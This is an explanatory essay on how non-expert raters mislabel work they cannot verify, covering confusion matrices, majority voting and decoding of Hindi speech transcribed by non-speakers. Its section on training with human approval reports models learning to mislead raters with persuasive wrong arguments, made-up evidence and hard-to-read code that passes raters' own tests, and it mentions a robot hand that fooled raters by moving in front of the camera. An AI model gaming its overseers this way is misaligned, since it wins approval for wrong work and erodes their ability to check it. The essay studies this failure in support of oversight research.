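# Getting reliable labels from non-expert raters who cannot verify what they judge

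## What is the difficulty in labelling something you cannot verify?

A label is a judgment about an item, such as which words are in a recording, which disease a scan shows, or what mark an essay deserves. Companies and researchers pay people, called raters, to label items in bulk, and use the labels to train AI systems, to test them, or simply as data. For much of this work, even a careful rater cannot tell whether a label is right, although the people paying usually assume that raters can. The three raters below are in this position.

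In *Labeling in the Wild* (Hasegawa-Johnson, Cole and colleagues, 2014), English-speaking online workers who knew no Hindi listened to two-second clips of Hindi radio and typed what they heard as nonsense syllables in English spelling.

A cardiologist who sees a shadow on a scan that may be a tumour cannot say what it is, but she can say with some confidence that the patient's trouble is not heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes using this kind of partial answer.

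A rater with no legal training who grades an AI system's answer to a legal question may be unable to tell whether it has identified the right law. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) includes a question from someone whose father got stuck on a speed bump, blocked the road, and received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT-4o accepted that name and explained the offence as unnecessary obstruction. A lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which is about breaking a traffic order for a particular road. Both answers sound confident but describe different offences, and a lay rater has no way to choose between them from the text alone, though he will still have a preference. When lay people in the UK did not know who had written which advice, they were slightly more willing to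 act on ChatGPT's than on the lawyers' (7.23 against 6.74 on a nine-point scale in one experiment, and 7.08 against 6.82 in a repeat). Nobody in those experiments graded the advice for legal accuracy, so the gap does not measure error.

### Language, expertise, and access

The transcriber does not know Hindi. Her hearing is fine and the recording is complete, so replaying it will not help her much, but a Hindi speaker could write the sentence down at once. The cardiologist has the scan, the time and the medical vocabulary, but she lacks the expertise to judge the scan, which would take years of training in another specialty.

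The layman's case is more mixed. He lacks some expertise, but much of what he needs is time and access to evidence, because a large part of checking a legal answer is looking things up. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The case at that volume and page is actually *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Anyone with a legal database can discover this, but legal skill alone is not enough. People who represent themselves in court mostly have no subscription to the commercial databases, and lawyers who filed false citations have blamed a lack of time. Checking is slow even for a machine. An AI agent built on GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps to check one short excerpt. False citations are also too common to ignore. GPT-5.1, the newest of the eight ChatGPT models that Liu and colleagues tested,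 got 6.57% of its case citations wrong, meaning that the case was missing or its name did not match. Specialist tools with their own legal databases also made errors. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) found that they hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

Raters can catch some errors by looking things up, but not all. A citation can point to a real case that does not support the claim, and a layman who does not understand the case cannot catch that.

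The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Money can buy database access, more hours and, where one can be found, a native speaker. Expertise is harder to buy, and nobody can be hired to supply it for work beyond every living expert. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) similarly separates haste and missing information, which better methods could fix, from tasks that people judge badly even with full information and plenty of time. Its example of missing information is a robot hand being trained to grasp an object. The raters saw only a flat picture, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked to them like reaching for it.

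### Errors and how to describe them

Ground truth is the correct label, such as the word the Hindi announcer said or the disease the patient has. The rater cannot check a label against it, and the organiser who hired the rater may not know it either.

Random error has no pattern. For example, a tired transcriber might type "n" for "m" once and get the same sound right a minute later. Systematic error recurs in the same direction for the same kind of item. Hindi has two sounds close to an English "t", one made with the tongue against the teeth and one with the tongue curled back. An English speaker will tend to write "t" for both, even when she is well rested.

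Errors are correlated when different raters make them on the same items more often than independent raters would. Two English speakers who have never met will probably merge the same two Hindi sounds at the same places in the recording. Keeping raters apart therefore does not make their errors independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2011), in *Epistemic Democracy with defensible premises*, illustrate this with economic advisers in 2007, who shared the same theories and had read the same reassuring bank balance sheets. They would have tended to be wrong together even if each had worked alone.

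To correct for errors an organiser needs a description of them, and the usual one is a confusion matrix, a table that gives, for each true label, the probability of each possible report. Suppose that a layman marks legal citations as real or fake, with these invented figures:

| True label | He reports "real" | He reports "fake" |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 95% | 5% |
| Fake | 70% | 30% |

One source for these figures is a calibration set, a batch of items that experts have already labelled. Here it might be 200 citations that a law librarian has looked up, 100 of them fake. The layman passes 70 of the fakes, which gives the bottom row. For the Hindi recordings, a Hindi-speaking linguist supplied the expert labels.

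An organiser who knows the matrix can treat the rater as a noisy channel, which takes in the truth and puts out a distorted version of it with known probabilities. Decoding means working back from the report to the most probable truth. Suppose one citation in ten is fake. Out of 1,000 citations, the layman will flag 30 of the 100 fakes and 45 of the 900 real ones, so a citation he flags has a 40% chance of being fake. If a second rater with the same matrix and independent errors also flags it, the chance rises to 80%. The organiser can therefore learn something from two poor raters, but only by knowing the matrix and being right that their errors are independent.

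### What a majority vote can and cannot do

Most organisers do something simpler, which is to ask several people and take the majority. Take fifteen raters who err independently and are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question. The majority is right when eight or more of them are right, and the probability of that is

Σ C(15, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(15−k), summed over k = 8 to 15,

where C(15, k) counts the ways to choose which k raters are right. The sum is about 0.79. As the group grows, the share of correct votes settles ever closer to 60%, so it falls below half more and more rarely. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result in 1785. A modern version for paid online raters, in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014), shows that enough workers who beat random guessing on average will label every item correctly with a probability as high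 as one likes. It costs money, since three raters per item triple the bill, but in principle an organiser can buy accuracy by the head.

By the same arithmetic, majority voting lowers accuracy when each rater is wrong more often than right. If each rater is right 40% of the time, the majority of fifteen is right about 21% of the time, and a larger group does worse.

Few raters are wrong more often than right on every kind of item. In a more realistic case, each rater is right 80% of the time on 70% of the items, but only 20% of the time on the other 30%, where something misleads them all. Their average accuracy is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%, slightly better than that of the raters in the first example. The table gives the probability that the majority is right, to the nearest per cent.

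| Number of raters | Each right 60% on every item | Each right 40% on every item | Each right 62% on every item | Each right 80% on 70% of items, 20% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 68% | 66% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% | 83% | 70% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 99% | 70% |

The last two columns start from the same average but diverge as raters are added. In the last one, voting makes the group nearly certain to be right on the 70% and nearly certain to be wrong on the 30%, and adding more raters does not change this. *Jury Theorems* (2021), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Condorcet's result and its descendants, states the general rule that with very many such raters, the accuracy of the majority vote equals the share of cases in which the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the share in which they favour neither side.

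A larger group can be less accurate than a small one. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine economists who are right 99% of the time on easy problems and 49% of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of easy and hard problems. The average economist is right 74% of the time. A small panel's majority is right about 75% of the time, but a huge panel's is right only 50% of the time, because it is almost certain to be wrong on the hard problems. It would take on the order of ten thousand economists for the majority to be wrong on 98% of the hard problems, so the example is more a warning about the theory than about any real panel. But when each rater is right only 20% of the time, a handful of raters is enough to make the majority nearly always wrong.

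Condorcet's argument assumes that raters err independently and that they are competent, meaning right more often than wrong. Sorting the items more carefully does not secure both assumptions. Within a batch of items that mislead everyone in the same way, the raters' remaining errors may well be independent, but the raters are also wrong more often than right. *Jury Theorems* treats this as a basic tension, because independence is plausible only for narrowly sorted cases and competence only for broadly mixed ones.

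An organiser cannot recognise the 80/20 group from its votes. On every item, easy or misleading, about four raters in five choose one answer and one in five chooses the other, so any two raters agree 68% of the time. Raters who are right 80% of the time on every item would produce the same figures, but their majority verdict would be almost perfect. High agreement is therefore compatible with a majority that is wrong on three items in ten, and collecting more votes of the same kind will not help the organiser tell which group they have hired.

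Outside knowledge would settle which items are misleading, and could even undo the damage. A rater who is right 20% of the time on a yes-or-no question is as informative as one who is right 80% of the time, if the organiser knows to reverse the answer. If the organiser could pick out the misleading items and reverse the verdict on those alone, the ceiling would rise from 70% to 100%. With more than two possible answers, reversal is less useful because it rules out one answer without identifying the right one. A calibration set helps here only if the organiser breaks the results down by kind of item. From the 62% average alone, the organiser would wrongly expect the verdict of 101 raters to be right 99% of the time. The organiser needs to know that there are two kinds of item, and needs a way to recognise them among the items that no expert has looked at.

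### Why this matters to AI developers

AI developers depend on human ratings both to train systems and to measure how often their answers are right. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Casper and colleagues described in 2023 as the central method for refining large language models, people score or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the developer then trains the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Systematic error in the ratings makes a measurement wrong. When the ratings are used for training, the same error rewards the system for producing the wrong thing, as happened with the robot hand, so the share of work that raters misjudge may grow as training proceeds. An error rate from an earlier calibration set could then be out of date.

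These raters, called judges when they assess an AI system's answers, increasingly resemble the three described at the start. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that lists systematic human error among its problems, mentions judges who cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not evaluate unaided. For instance, the judge might have an AI assistant, or might watch two AI systems argue opposite sides.

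Someone can run a program or look up a citation, but much of what people now ask of AI systems is open-ended. A research report or a legal strategy has no short list of possible answers and no mechanical check, and it is not obvious what the rows and columns of a confusion matrix for it would be. This raises the questions of what an organiser must know about raters to recover the truth from their reports, and whether anyone can learn it when the work is open-ended.

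## How do people go wrong when they cannot check what they judge?

Raters who cannot tell whether an answer is right still have to give a verdict, so they judge by cues they can observe, such as how well the answer reads, what they have heard about its author, or how convincing the argument for it sounds. These cues are of some use, because right answers often read well and come from good sources. But when a wrong answer has the same cues, raters who rely on them will tend to accept it, which makes their errors systematic and correlated with one another.

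Researchers measure these errors by comparing non-experts' verdicts with those of experts or with a known answer. Most of the experiments mix several causes of error, and some of the errors come from haste rather than an inability to check.

### Fluent and long answers

Around 2020, researchers who built story-writing programs usually tested them by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for low pay, to score the stories. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) compared the workers' scores with English teachers' scores. They took 200 prompts from a Reddit fiction forum, each with a story by a Reddit user, and had GPT-2, an early language model, write stories for the same prompts. Three workers and three English teachers scored each story from 1 to 5. Nobody told the raters that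 a machine had written some of the stories.

| Raters and set-up | Relevance to prompt, human-written | Relevance to prompt, GPT-2 | Coherence, human-written | Coherence, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, one kind of story at a time | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 |
| Crowd workers, both stories side by side | 3.49 | 2.70 | 3.83 | 3.39 |
| English teachers, one kind of story at a time | 3.82 | 2.54 | 4.38 | 3.73 |

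Many of GPT-2's stories quickly strayed from the prompt, and the teachers scored them 1.28 points lower for relevance than the human-written ones. The workers who saw one kind of story at a time scored them only 0.02 to 0.27 points lower. The top row has ranges because different workers scored the human-written stories on three different days.

Teachers and workers both rated GPT-2's grammar about as good as the Reddit users', so a rater who went by how the sentences read would have scored the two kinds of story alike. The experiment cannot show that the workers did this, and there are other explanations. Many of them hurried. When Karpinska and colleagues dropped every worker who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story, they lost about 42% of the ratings on average. Workers who saw only rambling stories may also have scored them generously because they had nothing better to compare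 them with, which would explain why the gap in scores opened up when workers saw both kinds together.

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, found that Mechanical Turk workers were more likely to judge a text by its form than by its content, according to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate machine-written text. The teachers' results have held up better than the workers'. Karpinska and colleagues got the same pattern from three more teachers, and *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) reports that other English teachers also preferred the human-written stories, except on grammar, where they had no very clear preference.

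The evidence on length is less direct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a model that Singhal and colleagues trained in 2023 to get high scores from an automatic scorer. The scorer had learned from people's upvotes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. The model's answers became longer and worse. The voters may have liked long answers for their own sake, or good answers on the site may have tended to be long, in which case the error came from the scorer rather than the voters.

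### Errors that take knowledge to see

A mistranslation can still be a well-written sentence. To see that it is wrong, a rater has to know the original language well and sometimes read the surrounding sentences. For instance, if one paragraph introduces a person as a man and the translator calls him "she" in the next, nobody can find the error by reading only the sentence that contains it.

WMT, a yearly machine translation contest, used crowd workers to rank the systems. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark each error in the output of the top 2020 systems in two language pairs, with the whole document in view. The professionals produced a substantially different ranking and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic metrics also did better than the crowd workers. The professionals used a more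 exacting method, so expertise may not fully explain the difference between their ranking and the crowd workers'.

Some earlier studies had supported crowd ratings, but *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that they all used older translation systems, so their findings may not hold for better ones. In 2018, other researchers had claimed that machine translation was as good as a professional's, based on ratings by bilingual crowd workers. A rater who can spot garbled grammar is useful while systems still produce it. Once they stop, the remaining errors are more often ones she cannot see, so her error rate on wrong translations can rise even though her ability has not changed.

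Expert raters also miss things because they lack knowledge. Karpinska and colleagues brought two of their teachers together to discuss the stories they had disagreed on most. The teachers had often disagreed because one of them did not know a fact about the world that the story relied on. In about 20% of cases a teacher disagreed with her own earlier score, and after discussion the two agreed on about 80% of the stories. Experts' labels are therefore an imperfect substitute for ground truth, particularly for qualities such as coherence.

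### What raters expect

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people in the United States each work with one of six language models, from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each participant first read a page giving the name, release year and scores of a model from the same family. A third read about the model they would use, a third about a stronger one, and a third about a weaker one. Participants then used their own model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny acronyms.

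Before they had typed a word, the people who had read about a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 among those who had read about a weaker one. Three tasks later, the gap had narrowed but not closed. The description had no effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model that participants had really used. (GPT-5 marked the work, and human raters checked a sample of its marks.)

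Participants changed their opinions of the model as they used it, but these changes had little to do with how good their work was. On the two questionnaires, the regression coefficients for quality were −0.01 and 0.11, neither statistically significant. The coefficients for whether the model had met their expectations were 0.47 and 0.50, but this result is less informative, because saying that a model met your expectations is already close to saying that you think well of it.

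Morabito and colleagues conclude that public leaderboards based on users' preferences measure expectations at least as much as they measure the models. This goes further than their evidence, because each participant gave a general impression of one model, and nobody compared two answers or judged whether an answer was correct. The experiment does show that raters can start with an opinion and keep some of it through an hour or so of contrary experience, which would matter most where they have little other evidence. The model's description changed people's behaviour most in the acronym task, which has no right answer. Those who expected a stronger model stuck about twice as closely to the model's wording. However, everyone did the acronyms last, so the order of the tasks could also explain why the effect was largest there.

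Raters also have expectations about authors. The teachers who scored GPT-2's stories assumed a person had written them, and tried to work out what the author could have meant by passages that made no sense. They spent an average of 87 seconds on each of these stories, compared with 70 on each human-written one.

### Explanations that convince

AI systems usually give reasons for their answers, and many people use those reasons to check the answers. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works, using a model's answers to 40 competition-level maths problems, half of them wrong. The raters were 19 undergraduates who had passed a test in maths and English. Each judged eight answers without the model's working and eight others with it.

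The students were right 83.6% of the time without the working and 80.9% of the time with it. With 152 judgments of each kind, the difference is about four judgments, which could easily be chance. The working did not noticeably help them, though they were already doing well.

Zhu and colleagues also used language models as raters. When the models had to judge without reasoning first, they were right 55.0% of the time when shown only the answer and 84.8% of the time when also shown the working. The first figure is low partly because Zhu and colleagues had chosen problems on which such quick verdicts were right about half the time. Still, it makes sense that seeing the working would help a rater who has not solved the problem herself.

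For their larger tests, they needed a score that did not reward gullibility. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time. They sorted answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether the rater had judged it correctly without the reasons. They averaged the share of correct verdicts in each group once the rater had seen the reasons, so a rater who accepts everything scores 0.5.

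By this measure, better models did not give more useful reasons. Tulu 3.1, a small open model, gained up to 56 percentage points in accuracy on school arithmetic in the later stages of its training, while its score barely changed. Before one of those stages, which trains the model on preferences between pairs of answers, its reasons enabled raters to catch 71.7% of the wrong answers they had at first accepted. Afterward, they caught only 60.2%. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to have the lowest scores. This may be partly because a better model makes its remaining mistakes on harder questions. Rewriting the reasons in a clearer or simpler style did not reliably help, but adding outside information, such as a stronger model's fact-checks, did.

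All of these wider results come from language models used in place of people. The models agreed moderately with the students, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Training a model on human approval

Wen and colleagues studied what happens when developers train a model on the approval of raters who cannot fully check its work. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The raters were 35 people from the freelance site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They could consult the passage, but they had only three minutes, and its roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) would take perhaps a quarter of an hour to read. In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and ten students who knew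 Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

For each task, the raters judged answers to 250 questions without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after reinforcement learning from human feedback. As is usual, an automatic scorer replaced the raters during training. Wen and colleagues tried two scorers for the reading task, one trained on people's verdicts on the same kind of question and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot had shown that the students relied on a few simple tests.

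| Task and scorer | Raters' error rate, before | After training | Wrong answers accepted, before | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, scorer from similar questions | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, scorer from Chatbot Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the two columns are comparable. The models became barely more accurate, but raters approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the top row, raters choosing between two answers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

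The raters were still trying, but the answers had changed. The raters used their full three minutes on the reading task, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests than before. The untrained reading model's arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other, while the trained model's arguments stayed consistent and included more believable made-up evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the students relied on their tests. In one case, its program passed every test the students wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its layout was clear and the students easily found the mistake.

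Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found two serious problems in the code. During training, the model saw only the opening of each passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases was too little to settle the question. The automatic scorer did not see the passage. The model could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the scorer could not have recognised it, so the model could improve little except its persuasiveness. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic because real raters have no time to read everything, but their paper does not mention either restriction.

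Chandna and colleagues then re-ran one of the two reading set-ups with the full passage, a newer model, and instructions to reason before answering. Training now made the model much more accurate, raising its accuracy from 49% to 72% according to the main text, or from 36% to 70% according to the appendix. The passage made a large difference, but other changes mattered too. When they cut the passage again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the score rose. They did not repeat the work with human raters. Nor did they re-run the training on programs, where they also found that the set-up cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

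This criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, because a developer who lets the model and the scorer see the passage may get a more truthful model. The criticism does not cast doubt on the measurements of the raters, who had the passage and still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers from a model that had learned to argue better. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less.

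### Where non-experts judge well

The undergraduates who judged maths answers were right about five times in six. They were not professional mathematicians, but they could rework the problem and compare results. The crowd workers who compared two stories could tell that GPT-2's was less relevant to the prompt, because they had the prompt and both stories on the screen. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a similar 2020 result for machine-written text. Crowd workers found it very hard to judge whether a text was useful or repetitive, but were suitable for rating other qualities if researchers interpreted the results with care.

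The raters who succeeded had the evidence needed to answer the question, and enough skill and time to use it. These mattered more than professional standing. The Upwork raters had the passage but could not read it in three minutes. The Python students could write tests, but not enough to cover a difficult problem. An organiser therefore cannot certify a group of raters as reliable for every task, because the same students might do well on algebra and badly on a fifty-page proof.

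### What a model of rater error must include

To correct for these errors, a confusion matrix needs a row for right answers and separate rows for different kinds of wrong answer, because a wrong answer with a tidy argument and one that contradicts itself have very different chances of getting past a rater. Alternatively, its probabilities could depend on what the answer looks like in some other way. They would also have to depend on the conditions of the work, since just showing two stories together at least tripled the gap in relevance scores.

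The rater's knowledge also matters because it determines which errors she can notice. The model must account for several raters relying on the same cue as well.

The probabilities can also change when the AI system does. Suppose that half of a model's answers are wrong and that raters approve 70% of the right ones (an invented figure). Before training, raters in the top row of the last table accepted 41% of wrong answers, so an answer that one rater approves has a 63% chance of being right. If a second rater with independent errors also approves it, the chance is 74%. After training, raters accept 65.1% of wrong answers. If they still approve 70% of the right ones, the chances fall to 52% and 54%, and the organiser learns almost nothing from approval. An organiser who keeps using the old matrix will still believe the chances are 63% and 74%.

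Any calibration set therefore has to include answers from the current system, and someone has to label them correctly, which may be impossible for the most advanced work. The English speakers who transcribed Hindi are easier to model in this respect, because Hindi announcers aren't trained to sound right to English speakers.

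## How can people transcribe a language they do not know?

Developers train speech recognisers, programs that turn speech into text, on transcribed recordings. They usually hire native speakers to transcribe them, but native speakers of most languages are hard to find on the websites that sell this work. Some native speakers also have difficulty writing their own language, such as the Hokkien and Dinka speakers in *Mismatched crowdsourcing* (Hasegawa-Johnson, Jyothi and colleagues, 2017), who had done all their primary schooling in another language.

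Mismatched crowdsourcing replaces native speakers with people who do not know the language, and decodes the nonsense syllables they type. In *Acquiring Speech Transcriptions Using Mismatched Crowdsourcing*, Jyothi and Hasegawa-Johnson (2015) tested this with Hindi speech and Mechanical Turk workers unfamiliar with Hindi.

### From a spoken word to a decoded one

A Hindi speaker says a word, x. A worker listens to the recording and types the English letters that seem closest, y. Other workers do the same with the same recording, which gives transcripts y₁ to yₖ. The decoder then goes through a list of Hindi words and picks the x that maximises

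p(x) × p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x) × … × p(yₖ | x).

The first term, p(x), is the word's probability before anyone listens, which is higher for common words. Each p(yᵢ | x) is the probability that a worker who hears x will type yᵢ. These probabilities describe the noisy channel.

Multiplying the probabilities p(y | x) across workers is correct if the workers' errors are independent given the word. Workers can still share many errors. If most English speakers mishear a certain Hindi sound, p(y | x) already includes that tendency, and only the remaining variation between workers has to be independent.

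Suppose that 60% of workers who hear the Hindi word *pal* (moment) type "b" for its first sound and 40% type "p", while 95% of those who hear *bal* (strength) type "b" and 5% type "p". These figures are invented. If fifteen workers hear *pal*, typically nine will type "b" and six will type "p", so a majority vote wrongly gives *bal*. The decoder compares 0.6⁹ × 0.4⁶ with 0.95⁹ × 0.05⁶ and finds that this split is about 4,200 times as probable if the word was *pal*. Six people typing "p" is strong evidence for *pal* because workers rarely type "p" for a Hindi "b".

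Workers therefore do not need to be right more often than wrong. Jyothi and Hasegawa-Johnson require instead that any two different words x and x′ produce different distributions of transcripts, so that p(y | x) and p(y | x′) differ for at least one transcript y. If this condition holds and the organiser knows the channel, the probability of recovering the right word approaches 1 as the number of workers grows. If workers typed "b" 60% of the time for both *pal* and *bal*, adding more workers would not help separate the two words, and the decoder would have to choose whichever is more common in Hindi.

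### Learning how English speakers mishear Hindi

To estimate the channel, Jyothi and Hasegawa-Johnson built a calibration set from about an hour of Hindi speech in Australian radio podcasts. A Hindi speaker wrote out the speech sound by sound. Workers then transcribed it in clips one or two seconds long, because workers in a pilot had left out many of the sounds in longer clips. This produced up to 7,720 training pairs, each a string of Hindi sounds with the English letters a worker typed for it.

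The pairs do not show which letters go with which sound. If a worker types "puddop" for *pūrā*, the "dd" might stand for the "r", or for the "r" and part of a vowel. A standard procedure, expectation-maximisation, gets round this by alternating between two steps:

1. Using the current estimate of the channel, work out how probable each way of lining up the sounds and letters is in every pair. At the start, every sound is equally likely to produce any letter or pair of letters.
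2. Count how often each sound lines up with each letter or pair of letters, weighting each line-up by its probability, and turn the counts into a new estimate of the channel.

Each round makes the observed transcripts at least as probable as before. Across thousands of pairs, the letter "m" often appears where the Hindi has an "m", so the estimated probability of that match rises, which leaves fewer plausible ways to line up the letters around it.

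Jyothi and Hasegawa-Johnson stored the result in a finite-state transducer, a machine that reads one string of symbols and writes another by following arcs between a limited number of states. Theirs has an arc for every pairing of a Hindi sound with an English letter or two-letter sequence. Each arc's weight is the negative logarithm of its probability, so adding the weights along a path is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The most probable line-up of a Hindi word with a worker's letters is then the shortest path through the machine, which a computer can find quickly. The decoder uses that path's probability as its estimate of p(y | x), since one line-up is usually far more probable than the others.

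The finished channel contained some regular mishearings. Workers sometimes wrote the Hindi "p" and "k" as "b" and "g". At the start of a word, English speakers pronounce "p" and "k" with a puff of air. Hindi has versions without the puff, and to an English ear these resemble "b" and "g". Workers also spelled Hindi consonants that English lacks less consistently. If one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, the uncertainty about what they would type was 3.20 bits for those consonants and 2.67 bits for consonants that the two languages share.

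### How well it worked

For the test, Jyothi and Hasegawa-Johnson cut 200 clearly spoken words out of the recordings, and fifteen workers transcribed each one. In all, 134 people took part. The decoder chose from a vocabulary of 2,444 words, made up of every word in the recordings and the 1,000 most frequent words in a collection of Hindi text.

The decoder was wrong more than half the time with one transcript per word and 14.5% of the time with all fifteen. With all fifteen, its top four choices included the right word for more than 94% of the words. Adding a second worker reduced the error most, and each further worker helped less. Guessing among only the vocabulary words that differ from the right one by at most one sound would still be wrong 39.5% of the time.

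Jyothi and Hasegawa-Johnson made two changes to the formula. They treated every word as equally common, which makes p(x) constant, so the result depends only on the channel. They also took the square root of the negative logarithm of each transcript's probability before adding them up, which stops one bizarre transcript from ruling out a word that all the others support.

They then repeated the experiment with workers who had to type real English words. The pronunciation of a real word is known, whereas a program has to infer how a worker meant "waatap" to sound. But the error rate doubled to 30%, because workers often could not find an English word close to what they had heard and had to discard some of the information about its sound.

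Their worked example is *pūrā*, which means "whole". The table gives what each worker typed, the word the decoder chose from that transcript alone, and the word it chose from all the transcripts up to that point. Some of the decoded words are English because the Hindi vocabulary included English words such as "voting".

| Worker | Typed | Decoded alone | Decoded with all so far |
|---|---|---|---|
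| 1 | poring | reporting | reporting |
| 2 | puda | paḍā | paḍegā |
| 3 | raab | rāhat | paḍegā |
| 4 | waatap | voting | paḍegā |
| 5 | fotup | voter | pratī |
| 6 | forup | foreign | foreign |
| 7 | puddop | paḍtā | paḍā |
| 8 | pooda | pūjā | **pūrā** |
| 9 | puda | paḍā | **pūrā** |
| 10 | purap | **pūrā** | **pūrā** |
| 11 | poduck | kaḍak | **pūrā** |
| 12 | purap | **pūrā** | **pūrā** |
| 13 | poodal | paḍtāl | **pūrā** |
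| 14 | foora | for | **pūrā** |
| 15 | foodap | voting | **pūrā** |

None of the first eight transcripts gives *pūrā* when decoded individually, but decoding the eight together does, and adding the remaining transcripts does not change the answer. A majority vote would have failed, because only two of the fifteen transcripts individually decode to *pūrā*, which ties it with *paḍā* and the word "voting". Voting on each letter would also have failed, because seven workers typed a "d" in the middle of the word and only five typed an "r". *Pūrā* wins because it fits nearly every transcript tolerably, while each rival fits a few well and the rest badly.

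### How much information was missing

Jyothi and Hasegawa-Johnson also estimated how much more information a perfect decoder would need to identify a word after reading the transcripts. Picking one word from 2,444 equally likely ones takes log₂ 2,444, or about 11.26 bits. They estimated that the transcripts reduced this uncertainty to less than 2 bits (the conditional entropy), which is less than the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely words. Another source, such as the rest of the sentence, might supply the missing information.

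The obvious way to estimate this figure is to average −log₂ q(x | y) over the test words, where q(x | y) is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct word. Errors in the channel model can only raise this average, so it is an upper limit. The average fell at first but then rose with more workers, even though an extra transcript cannot destroy information. The formula multiplies in the channel model's small errors once for every worker, so with fifteen workers the decoder could be very confident of a wrong word.

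To get a tighter limit, they imagined a helper who supplies the answer whenever the decoder does worse than a blind guess, and they charged the full 11.26 bits for each such answer:

H(X | Y) ≲ (1/N) × [(N − N₀) × log₂ 2,444 + Σ −log₂ q(xᵢ | yᵢ)] + H₂(N₀/N)

N is the number of test words, N₀ is the number that need no help, and the sum runs over those N₀ words. The last term, H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), is the information needed to indicate which words need help. This formula gives the estimate of less than 2 bits.

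An organiser should therefore be wary of a decoder's confidence even when its answers are mostly right. The independence assumption is one possible cause of misplaced confidence. All fifteen workers heard the same recording, so if the announcer swallowed a syllable, they would all miss it, and the formula would count their answers as fifteen separate pieces of evidence. Choosing clearly spoken words reduces the problem but makes the test easier than transcribing ordinary speech.

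### Continuous speech and new languages

Continuous speech is harder because the number of word sequences the decoder has to consider grows exponentially with length. *Transcribing continuous speech using mismatched crowdsourcing* (Jyothi and Hasegawa-Johnson, 2015) reported a word error rate of just under 45% on short clips with a large vocabulary, and estimated that the workers' transcripts lost just under 5 bits of information.

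A speech recogniser can learn from a transcript with almost half its words wrong if the transcript marks which parts are uncertain. A probabilistic transcript does this by listing several possible sounds at each point, with a probability for each. For the start of the word "cat", it might list "k" at 50%, "g" at 40%, and no sound at 10%.

In *Adapting ASR for Under-Resourced Languages Using Mismatched Transcriptions*, Liu, Jyothi and colleagues used such transcripts without any calibration data in the target language. They learned the channel from six other languages and assumed that English speakers would mishear the seventh in much the same way, which they admitted was not entirely accurate. Ten workers transcribed each clip. Even the most probable version of each transcript was poor. Phone error rates, which count wrong, missing and added sounds as a share of the sounds spoken, ranged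 from 50% for Swahili to 71% for Dutch.

They then used the probabilistic transcripts to adjust a recogniser trained on other languages. The table gives its phone error rate on new recordings. In self-training, a recogniser was trained on its own output for five or six hours of untranscribed speech. The last column is for a recogniser trained on 40 minutes of speech transcribed by native speakers.

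| Language | No transcripts in the language | Self-training | Mismatched transcripts | Native transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
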